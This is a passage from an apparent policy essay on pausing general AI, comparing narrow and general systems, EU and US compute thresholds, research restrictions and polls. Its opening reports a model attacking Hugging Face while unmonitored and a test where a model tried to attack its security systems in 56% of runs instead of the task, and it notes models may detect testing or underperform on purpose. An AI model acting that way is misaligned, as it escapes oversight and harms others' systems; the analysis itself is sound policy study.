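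The attack on Hugging Face, Newport's main example of reckless development, exposed a weakness in capability thresholds. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company wasn't running its monitoring on the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company now requires monitoring when it trains its most capable models by trial and error. The monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds about 20% to the computing required.

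A safeguard that starts only when a model passes a test can't protect anyone during the test. Google's policy has this gap, because it requires safeguards against misuse before a model is released outside the company but not during internal use or further development. A developer could avoid this by assuming a new model is dangerous until tests show otherwise, but that would make every training run more expensive.

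OpenAI later recreated the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face attack, and gave models the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do this in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, although it is the better hacker. A rule based only on the ability to cause harm, and not the tendency to cause it, would therefore treat Astra as the more dangerous of the two. That is right if the worry is that a criminal might get hold of the model, but not if it is what the model might do unprompted.

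The incidents don't show that the models' generality was the problem. The models were general-purpose, but they were doing one kind of task, and a system that could only hack might have caused the same damage with the same access. Supporters of a pause on general AI can reply, also consistently with the disclosures, that the best hacking systems came from general training, so stopping that training would slow progress in hacking too.

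### Narrow models that design molecules and proteins

The best-known example of danger from a narrow system is the drug-design model that the Future of Life Institute cited in 2023. Urbina and colleagues (2022) described it in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. While preparing for a conference on the misuse of new technology, researchers at a small American company tested whether their model could propose poisons instead of medicines. In under six hours, it produced about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including several known chemical weapons and many new molecules.

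The researchers didn't make any of them. The model's predictions could have been wrong, and a terrorist would still have to obtain the ingredients, produce the substance and survive doing so. We therefore can't learn much from the study about how much easier an attack would be. But it does show that a narrow system that can't hold a conversation or act on its own can do part of the work of designing a weapon.

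Biological design models raise a similar worry. These narrow systems learn from DNA or protein sequences and can suggest new ones. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies concluded that such models could design simple things such as toxins, but not a new virus from scratch. Later that same year, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the genomes worked. These viruses are harmless to people and far simpler than those that cause pandemics.

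RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading biological tools in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025) and put 13 in the highest category of concern. Eight of those 13 were fully open, so anyone could download and change them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, cited a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Most of these tools are probably harmless and don't need safeguards, but the figure suggests that their developers rarely take the precautions that OpenAI or Anthropic takes before a release.

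Narrow and general models help different people. An expert can get more from a specialised design tool because she knows what to ask for and what to do with the answer. A beginner is more likely to benefit from a chatbot that explains things and corrects mistakes. OpenAI's biological thresholds follow roughly this division, with help for beginners at the High level and help for experts creating new threats at the Critical level. A general-purpose agent might also operate the specialised tool for a beginner. If so, a pause on general AI would somewhat reduce the danger from narrow AI, even if it exempted every narrow model.

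### A lower limit for biological models

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 treated biological models more strictly than others. It required companies to tell the government about any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Companies had to report how they protected the weights and what their safety tests found, but they didn't need permission to train. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

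The lower limit made sense because biological models are much smaller than language models, and none would have reached the general limit. ESM3, a 2024 protein model, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the biological limit and a hundredth of the general one.

Even so, the order used computing power and type of data as a rough proxy for danger. Aguirre estimates that AlphaFold took about a five-hundredth of the computation needed to reach the biological limit. The 2022 drug model, which had made many people worry about narrow AI, almost certainly took far less, and it was trained on molecules rather than biological sequences, so the order would not have covered it. A rule based on ability could cover such a model, but someone would have to know that the model existed and test it, which is much harder with thousands of small research groups than with a dozen large companies.

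### Which harms need breadth or autonomy

Some harms depend more than others on how broad a system is, or on how freely it can act without a person. The table reflects a judgement about the most typical form of each harm.

| Harm | Does it need breadth? | Does it need autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss of control | Probably | Yes |
| Mass job loss | Mostly | Partly |
| Weapons design | No | No |
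| Surveillance | No | No |
| Discrimination | No | No |

Narrow machines have eliminated whole occupations, as automatic exchanges did for most telephone operators. But people who lose one kind of job to a narrow machine can usually find another, because the machine can't do that one too. A general-purpose system might learn the new job before they do, so unemployment across the whole economy depends mostly on the breadth of an AI's abilities and only partly on its autonomy. If five lawyers with chatbots can do the work of ten, a firm can dismiss the other five without letting the AI do anything on its own.

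AI can enable harmful surveillance without being general or acting on its own. In 2019, *The New York Times* reported that police in the Chinese city of Sanmenxia had used facial recognition 500,000 times in a month to check whether residents were Uyghurs. The software was narrow, and officers decided what to do with its results. General-purpose AI could make surveillance worse, because a language model can read and summarise millions of private messages that no police force has the staff to read.

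The Sanmenxia system was also discriminatory by design. Discrimination can be unintended too, as with Allstate's Maryland pricing plan. In both cases, the harm came from what the tool measured and how an institution meant to use the results.

### Testing a rule about narrow AI

Schwab and colleagues instead treat loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as dangers that "do not attach to narrow AI systems". They used this rule to decide which provisions in the laws and policies of twenty jurisdictions were really about general-purpose AI. Because they used it to sort provisions, a mistake in the rule would affect their counts more than their argument. But legislators might be tempted to adopt the same rule, because it would let them exempt narrow AI systems from their strictest laws without checking what those systems can do.

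The part about weapons doesn't hold. Schwab and colleagues define this danger as AI significantly increasing someone's ability to develop or use such weapons. A design tool could do that for a government laboratory or another skilled group even if it could do nothing else. It may be true that no narrow tool has yet made a large difference in practice, but their rule covers all narrow AI, including future tools. A law that followed their rule would have exempted ESM3 and the drug model without anyone testing them.

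Their rule does better on loss of control, though it conflicts with part of their definition. That definition includes systems that recursively improve themselves, and an AI that did only AI research might be fairly narrow. It also includes systems that people can't reliably interrupt or shut down, and even simple software can be hard to stop. The Morris worm, a program that a student released in 1988, copied itself onto thousands of computers and overloaded many of them, though it wasn't AI and could do very little besides spread.

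However, engineers worked out how to stop the worm within days, because it couldn't respond to their efforts. An AI that stayed out of control permanently would have to keep outwitting people in several fields, so it would probably need broad abilities. Legislators could therefore reasonably focus on general-purpose AI in rules about permanent loss of control, as long as they also covered AI that does AI research. They shouldn't exempt narrow AI from rules about weapons.

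### What a pause on general AI would leave

If governments paused only the training of new general-purpose models, police could keep using facial recognition, insurers could keep using pricing software, and laboratories could keep releasing biological design models. Astra, whose hacking ability OpenAI rates as Critical, would also stay on sale unless the pause covered the use of existing models. Some pause proposals would restrict a little more. For example, training ESM3 took slightly more computation than the MIRI draft treaty would allow, so it would have required an exemption. PauseAI's training ban would not have applied to it.

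Supporters of a pause can accept all this and still think a pause is worthwhile. They want to stop general AI because they think nobody could reverse a loss of control, and they can leave other harms to ordinary regulation, such as laws on discrimination, privacy and dangerous materials.

This reply is convincing about discrimination, because the victims are alive, they can often show what happened to them, and a court can order compensation. Regulators can sometimes act earlier, as Maryland did when it rejected Allstate's plan. The reply is less convincing about surveillance, because the government that would have to enforce the law may be the one using the cameras. But a pause on general AI wouldn't solve that problem either.

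The reply is weakest for weapons, because a law that punishes people after a pandemic comes too late. In the rules that Schwab and colleagues examined, prohibitions covered what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so authorities usually can't enforce them until harm has occurred. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction they examined legally required developers to evaluate their models. These rules are for general-purpose AI, which legislators have given far more attention than narrow biological models, so the rules for biological models are probably no stricter.

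Ordinary regulation could still prevent some attacks without controlling AI. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested something dangerous, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that screening software had missed some AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins, and that updates let it catch most of them. This check works whether the design came from a narrow model, a chatbot or a person. It doesn't help against the toxic molecules in the 2022 study, which aren't made from DNA, so governments would also need to control their ingredients.

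Supporters of a pause who worry about dangerous abilities also have a reason to care about breadth, because a good result on a list of tests proves less the broader a model is. A capability threshold works only for abilities that someone has thought to test. If Aguirre is right about predictability, testers will miss more in a general-purpose model than in a protein model. A general-purpose model may also detect that it is being tested or do badly on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats this as a separate question in its assessment of weapons risk.

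A government could combine the two approaches by pausing the training of the most capable general models and requiring tests for any model, however narrow, that might help with weapons of mass destruction. Neither rule would apply to software that analyzes mammograms. If the 2025 index is a fair guide, the testing rule would affect few developers of narrow AI, since even among 57 leading biological tools, only 13 were in the highest category of concern.

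## How a law could separate narrow from general AI

A law that stopped general AI but allowed narrow AI would need a test that developers, inspectors and judges could all apply. Nobody would confuse a tumour detector with Claude Fable 5.2, so the test would matter mainly for systems in between, such as a model that only writes software, and for companies that would gain by passing off a general model as a narrow one.

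### The European Union's test

The EU's AI Act already puts special duties on the developers of general-purpose models. It defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the developer sells it. This gives a developer nothing to measure, so in July 2025 the EU's executive published a more practical test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under this test, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

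- It took more than 10²³ FLOP to train.
- It can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text.

The Commission would have preferred to judge generality directly, but decided that nobody could write a precise list of the tasks a general model must do. Training compute is easier to estimate, and it grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training data. The AI Act's preamble suggests a billion parameters and a large amount of data as signs of generality, and training such a model takes roughly 10²³ FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with a billion parameters would reach the limit after about 17 trillion tokens. The law firm Freshfields noted that an earlier draft had set the limit ten times lower, at 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised it after deciding that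 its examples of smaller models, which universities and other non-commercial groups had built for research, were unrepresentative.

The Commission included the condition about language because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it thinks no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It also included image and video generators, which are usually narrower, because they can make many different things.

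The Commission gives examples of models that the test leaves out even though each took 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the limit. It excludes a model that only plays chess or video games, and one that only predicts the weather, because neither generates language, or images or video from text. A transcription model meets both conditions because it produces text, but the Commission still excludes it if transcription is all it can do competently. It treats models that read text aloud or compose songs in the same way. It also excludes a sound-effects model that can produce speech but can't keep the content consistent through a short conversation.

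Two of the Commission's examples don't quite fit the test. It says that models for increasing the resolution of images and for filling in damaged parts of them meet both conditions. But the second condition refers to making images from text, and these models start from an image. This mistake doesn't affect the result, since both models are narrow.

For any large model that produces language, then, the answer depends on whether it can do a wide range of tasks. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) criticizes the guidelines for leaving "significant generality" undefined. The missing definition isn't a problem for transcription models, but it might be for a model that only writes software. The Commission counts code as text, so a large coding model would meet both conditions. Its developer could say that programming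 is one task. A regulator could reply that programs can keep accounts, control robots and train other models. The regulator would have the better argument, but the guidelines don't settle the question.

The exception also works in the other direction, so a smaller model can count as general-purpose if it is unusually capable across many tasks. This lets the law cover an efficient model that stays below the limit, but only if someone notices the model.

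The EU can tolerate some vagueness because most of the duties are light. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer whose model is wrongly classed as general has some extra paperwork. Companies would have far more reason to dispute the classification if it decided whether they could train a model at all. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Hardly anyone has had a chance to test the guidelines yet. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

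### The presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than a higher limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. Systemic risks are those that come with the most advanced models and could have a significant effect on the EU market. The developer must then test the model for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The higher limit applies only to models that already count as general-purpose, so it doesn't measure breadth. A weather model could take 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and its developer would have none of these duties.

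A developer that reaches the limit, or learns that it will, has two weeks to notify the Commission. It can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the limit, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The developer therefore has to show that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't belong in the category, while the Commission has to show that a model below it does. A law on pausing general AI could borrow this arrangement, since the developer knows far more about its model than any regulator does.

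The total includes the computation a developer used to generate training data, even data it later threw away. It leaves out computation used for failed experiments and for synthetic data that anyone can download. Leaving out public synthetic data could create a loophole if one company published a large model's output and another trained on it. Aguirre's stricter way of counting would close that loophole. Developers' estimates may also be wrong by up to 30%, so a model with an estimated total of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might be above the limit.

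The 10²⁵ limit is already becoming outdated. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that dozens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. Its research arm had published six reports the previous October on questions such as how to categorise models and where to set the limits (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025). The Act requires the Commission to adjust the limit when technology makes this necessary, but sets no deadline.

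### Definitions in American state law

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, first defines a "foundation model" and then picks out the largest ones. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A foundation model must meet three conditions:

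- Its developer trained it on a broad data set.
- Its developer designed it for generality of output.
- People can adapt it to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

A frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows that New York's final law defines the term in almost identical wording.

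The condition about design is the weakest of the three, because it depends on what the developer intended. A company could train a huge model on most of the internet, find that it can do almost anything, and insist that it only meant to build a coding assistant. A court might not believe this, especially if the company's emails described broader plans. Even so, the European wording is safer, because it depends on what the model can do. GPT-4's trainers didn't intend or foresee many of its abilities, and a definition should cover such abilities.

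In practice, most narrow AI falls far below the limit of 10²⁶ operations, so for now hardly any of its developers will have to argue about what "generality of output" means. Training AlphaFold, for example, took less than one ten-thousandth of that number. The following table applies the European and Californian tests to systems of different sizes.

| System | General-purpose in the EU? | Presumed systemic risk in the EU? | Frontier model in California? |
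|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription model, 10²⁴ FLOP | No, because it is narrow | No | No |
| Weather model, 10²⁴ FLOP | No, because of its output | No | No |
| ESM3 (proteins), about 10²⁴ FLOP | Probably not, because of its output | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | Yes | No |
| New frontier model, 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both tests sort these systems sensibly if the aim is to find general models. But they leave out ESM3, so neither would help much with the danger from biological design tools.

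New York's law still covered distilled models when it was enacted in December 2025, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The final version adopted California's test, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports, and that test has no separate rule for distillation. This made the law simpler, but a developer can now transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one that doesn't count as a frontier model.

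SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. The department must consider whether a developer can know before training that the law will apply, whether this is simple to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute meets all three criteria fairly well. The same criteria are useful for judging any measure of generality.

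### Google DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a scale that rates how well a system performs separately from how many things it can do, so a narrow system and a general one can be at the same level. The colleagues included Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI two decades earlier.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
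|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | As good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| Expert | Better than about 90% of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | Better than about 99% of skilled adults | AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

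To reach a given level as a general system, an AI must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, though it can be much better at some of them. Autonomy has a separate scale because a person may still make every decision when using a capable system.

The two columns are a good way to explain why AlphaFold isn't a step below AGI. But a law would have to specify which tasks are on the list and how many make "most", and Morris and colleagues left the choice of tests for later work. They expected any good set of tests to keep changing as people thought of new tasks. That is sensible for researchers, but it wouldn't let a company tell whether next year's model would be legal.

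### A percentage score for AGI

In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model from psychology, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities on the basis of more than a century of test results. They chose ten areas, gave each a weight of 10%, and tested AI systems on narrower skills within each area. A system that did everything a well-educated adult can do would score 100%.

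| Area (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

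The individual scores are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, so it could solve a hard problem and not remember it the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired by such amnesia, and that developers can hide the gap, for example by giving a model a very long document to consult in place of a real memory.

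A law that banned models above some score, say 85%, would be easy to get around. A developer could leave out vision and hearing, which together make up 20% of the score. The model could then be perfect at everything else and score only 80%. It would still be able to write software, plan and persuade people, and the developer could connect it to a separate vision system later. Equal weights are a reasonable choice for describing human abilities, but they have little to do with how dangerous a model is.

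Both measures also fail California's question about timing, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A developer could forecast the score, but the forecast might be wrong, and the developer would have a strong incentive to guess low. Outside verification is difficult too, because developers could train on the government's questions if they were published and would have to trust its marking if they were secret. Even the MIRI draft treaty, which is meant to prevent superintelligence, doesn't use a measure of intelligence to decide which training runs to stop. In it, Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which an inspector could hardly test for.

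Such measures could still be useful after training, because confirming that a system is narrow is easier than finding the exact point at which a general one becomes AGI. A real transcription model would score close to zero in most of the ten areas, and the result wouldn't depend much on the choice of questions. The European Commission says it may use benchmarks in future to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Testers would need access to the model itself, because a developer can train a general model to refuse everything except transcription.

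### Passing off a general model as narrow

PauseAI wants to stop the training of large general models but allow narrow ones. It has deliberately not defined "narrow". Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* explains that companies would have strong incentives to stretch any definition. PauseAI instead relies on its limits on parameters, compute and expected capabilities.

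This doesn't avoid the problem, because those limits apply only to "general" models. A company with a very large model would argue that it wasn't general. PauseAI hints at what it means by the term, since it wants to restrict models that can manipulate people, plan strategically and write code, but not the image classifiers in self-driving cars. A law could turn this into a rule that no model with those abilities counts as narrow, whatever its purpose. That would at least settle the case of the coding model.

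A law could instead rely on size alone, with no exemption for narrow AI. This would be simpler, and today it would affect few narrow systems. But a narrow model can be large for good reasons, as a self-driving model might be. Its developer could ask for an individual exemption, but would have to prove that the model was narrow. This requirement would remove much of the benefit of stretching the definition of narrow AI.

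A company may also have an honest reason to build AI that is hard to classify as narrow or general. Suppose a hospital supplier wants an assistant for cancer doctors. The assistant is more useful if it can read scans, summarise research, explain treatments to patients and analyse trial data. An assistant that does all of this well is close to a general-purpose model, even though every task concerns cancer. A law that defined narrow AI by subject matter would allow it, but a law that defined narrow AI by range of abilities probably wouldn't.

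### Specialised products built on general models

Many products that look narrow are general models with a specialised interface, which is why Relins and Birks want rules to be based on the underlying model. The EU and the American states already base their rules on the model, and companies that build products on it have few of the duties. In New York, a company that only uses or builds on someone else's model isn't a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. In the EU, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a model developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP.

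These rules suit laws about paperwork and safety testing, because the original developer is in the best position to do both. They would be too loose for a pause, because a company could make an existing model much more capable with a third of the compute behind a frontier model. The MIRI draft therefore has a separate, fixed limit on further training of old models.

A pause on training wouldn't remove specialised products, since companies could keep building them on existing models. But if a company's cancer assistant stopped improving, the company would have a good commercial reason to ask for a better general model to run it on, and could cite cancer care as a sympathetic example.

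A company can also use a general model to train one that really is narrow. It might have a large language model label a million X-ray reports and then train a small classifier on the labels. The classifier can only classify such reports, so a law can safely treat it as narrow. The company could keep making such tools from existing general models throughout a pause.

### Many narrow services that do general work together

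Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) poses a more basic problem for laws that test one model at a time. Drexler thought people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from a large collection of services, each doing a limited job, without building a single all-purpose agent. One service might translate documents, another design circuits and a third check the designs for faults. The collection would become general because some services would develop new ones when a customer wanted something that no existing service could do.

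Drexler regarded this as a safer route than AGI, since each service would have a bounded task and people would direct the whole system. But a regulator could then face general ability that no single model has. Suppose a company trains a thousand services with just under 10²² FLOP each. Training them all would take nearly 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but each service would be below the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model, and none would need approval under the MIRI draft.

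The loophole is smaller than it looks, because something has to coordinate the services. The coordinator needs a broad understanding of language and the world to turn a vague request into tasks, choose a service for each, and notice when one has failed. It would probably be a general-purpose model, so a law could cover the coordinator even if it didn't cover the individual services.

Language models can already coordinate narrow tools well. Under most of the pause proposals, a company could connect a language model from before the pause to hundreds of new narrow tools for chemistry, finance or hacking. The combined system would be more capable than anything available when the pause began, even though nobody had trained a new general model. It might not improve as quickly as a newly trained model would, because the language model could misinterpret its tools' output. A long pause would still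 need a rule for combined systems, such as one requiring safety tests when a company gives an existing model a powerful new set of tools.

Drexler's services that build other services are the most important case. They do AI research, so rules like California's SB 27 could apply to them if the company is large enough, even if every component is narrow.

### When less computing is enough

A fixed limit on training compute gets weaker as developers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues use an estimate from 2024 that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the time it takes for the requirement to fall tenfold is

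t = ln(10) / ln(3) ≈ 2.1 years

An ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would therefore take 10²⁴ after 2.1 years, 10²³ after 4.2 years and 10²² after 6.3 years. Sixteen H100 chips could reach the last figure in a week.

The same trend affects inspections. The MIRI draft lets people keep up to sixteen H100s without monitoring. If the threefold trend continued, a single H100 could do the work of those sixteen in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary home computers could eventually train dangerous models, and they don't want any government to monitor those computers.

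Progress may also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. An inspector can plan for a steady decline but would have little warning of another sudden drop like this one.

More recent figures suggest that threefold may be too low. The estimate that Carlsmith used in 2026, a halving every eight months, is almost the same rate (about 2.8-fold a year). But Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, and one way to meet it is to make progress at twice the normal rate. If twice the normal rate means an 81-fold combined gain in computing power and efficiency in a year, efficiency would have to rise ninefold if both sped up equally, or 27-fold if computing power still only tripled.

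| Yearly fall in the computation needed | From 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP | From 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP | From 10²⁵ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 6.6 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| Ninefold | 1 year | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 27-fold | 8 months | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |

The last two rows are scenarios, since Anthropic's statement was partly a forecast and gave no figure for efficiency. They also assume no pause. If companies stopped training larger models, they would have fewer chances to test new methods at full scale, and progress would probably slow, though it might not slow much if existing AI systems kept doing research. A government that wanted its limit to last five years would be unwise to plan on the threefold rate alone.

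Limits on compute become outdated in two opposite ways. As companies spend more, more models exceed the limit, which is the problem Bertuzzi described. As methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less compute, so equally capable models can fall below the limit. If the EU's 10²⁵ limit marked a worrying level of ability in mid-2023, three years of threefold annual progress would have reduced the compute needed to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP by the time the AI Office could enforce the limit. Raising the limit would solve the first problem and make the second worse. The EU's power to designate smaller models partly addresses this, because the Commission could raise the limit and still deal with an efficient model individually. California's annual review is slower, since the Department of Technology can only make recommendations and a threefold change could happen between reviews.

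### Restricting research

The other answer is to slow the research that makes training more efficient. The MIRI draft would restrict research on new methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across many small sites, better AI chips, and new ways to manufacture them. A division of the treaty's technical body would class each restricted topic as either controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research, and nobody could fund, publish or teach banned research.

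Under the draft, research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. This condition is hard to apply because methods often spread beyond the field they were invented for. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on machine translation, which was then a narrow task. A regulator who judged the work by its application would have approved it. Stopping it because of its later effects on general AI would have meant banning an improvement in translation.

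Under the draft's simpler rule for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would check the training code against it. The inspectors wouldn't have to predict whether a new method might help general AI, because any unlisted method would be forbidden until the technical body added it. An unfamiliar method would also be a sign that someone had been doing restricted research. The list would cover network design, data preparation and the training process, but not prompting, which leaves a model's parameters unchanged.

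This would be easier to enforce than a judgement about purpose, but it would also restrict some work on narrow AI. A company training a self-driving model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP couldn't use its own improved method, even if the method was only for driving, unless the technical body approved the method or gave the company an exemption. A small tumour detector would need far less than 10²² FLOP, so its developer could ignore the list. But if that developer discovered a much better way to train neural networks in general, publishing it might be illegal.

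Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the restrictions because few people do the most important research. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred matter most. Governments could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. However, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. A new idea could come from any of them, and many work on narrow applications. The draft would also let governments monitor researchers in "adjacent" fields, so a specialist in medical imaging might have to explain her work to an inspector.

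The draft's historical precedents give it mixed support. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, but building a bomb also takes rare materials that governments can guard. The draft also cites American controls on cryptography, which the US government treated as a weapon until 1996. Strong encryption spread around the world anyway, because software is easy to copy. A more efficient training method is more like encryption than uranium, although using it on a large scale would still require chips.

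Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that the restrictions may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". They want them anyway because they calculate that, without limits on research, a cap on training compute might hold back general AI for a few years while narrow AI continued almost unaffected. To keep the cap effective for decades, governments would have to supervise some of the research that narrow AI depends on.

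## What the public understands, and how wording changes support for a pause

Most polls find that Americans want AI to develop more slowly, and campaigners cite these polls as a mandate for restrictions. But the results show majority support for a pause on general AI only if respondents had general AI in mind. If some were thinking of chatbots and others of hospital scanners, it's harder to tell which proposal they would vote for.

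### What people count as AI

In 2018, researchers randomly split 2,000 Americans into four groups and asked one group which of ten products used AI. They asked the other groups the same question about automation, machine learning or robotics. The researchers didn't define these terms, and all ten products used AI or machine learning. *General attitudes toward AI* reports that 63% of the AI group picked virtual assistants such as Siri, 56% picked driverless cars and 54% picked drones that need no human controller. Fewer than half picked Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging, or recommendations from Netflix and Amazon.

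People recognised AI most easily in machines that talk or move by themselves. Some of the mistakes were probably carelessness, since only 68% of the robotics group picked industrial robots. People also tend to stop calling something AI once it becomes commonplace, which is known as the "AI effect". The experiment suggests that many people who hear "pause AI" wouldn't think of their translation app. It can't show whether people confuse narrow AI with general AI, because none of the ten products was general-purpose in today's sense.

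ChatGPT has since changed what people think of when they hear "AI". In October 2025, 500 American adults said whether AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and an AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* reports that most had been thinking of tools like ChatGPT or Gemini, while others had been thinking of search engines, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic. Second Raven promotes such interviews as better than ordinary polls, so it has an interest in finding that ordinary polls mislead. Even so, its results suggest that most respondents to a recent poll about "AI" have general-purpose AI in mind.

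The interviews also showed that people who had considered only AI's effects on individuals were much more positive about it than those who had considered its effects on society. In the first group, 62% thought the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. In the second, the figures were 31% and 39%. Nobody assigned people to these groups, so the second group may have been more worried to begin with.

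### Forecasts that don't fit together

The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey, which tracks American opinion on AI and morality, asked in 2023 when various kinds of AI would exist. The median answer was two years for AGI, five years for "human-level AI" and five years for superintelligence. Most definitions require AGI to match people at a wide range of work, so it shouldn't arrive three years before human-level AI.

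The survey did not define any of the three terms. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) explains that the survey's designers defined only a few basic terms, such as "sentience" and "large language models", to make the survey easier to answer. Someone who takes "general" to mean only "broad" could reasonably expect AGI to come first. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought in 2023 that AGI already existed by that standard. The medians show that the public doesn't share the usual technical meaning of AGI, but they don't show that people mistake it for narrow AI.

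Two later polls provide better evidence of confusion. In the autumn of 2025, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI. In the survey, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read a description of "expert-level AI", which would work autonomously and match skilled experts at many tasks, including managing a company's strategy for years. About half (49%) expected it within two years.

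Six months later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how AI would compare with professionals at various tasks in ten years. Only 33% thought it would be at least as good as people at running a business. The samples were different, and the first poll had told people that several large companies were working on expert-level AI, which may have made it seem close. But a system would have to be able to do the tasks on YouGov's list to fit the whole description of expert-level AI. Many people probably answer questions about a level of AI without working out what AI at that level would have to do.

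### Medicine, weather forecasts and other uses

People distinguish between uses of AI. In the same YouGov poll, 33% thought AI was already better than professionals at predicting the weather, and 22% thought it was worse. For diagnosing medical conditions, 22% said better and 38% worse, and for surgery, 14% said better and 48% worse. Depending on the task, 13% to 25% were unsure.

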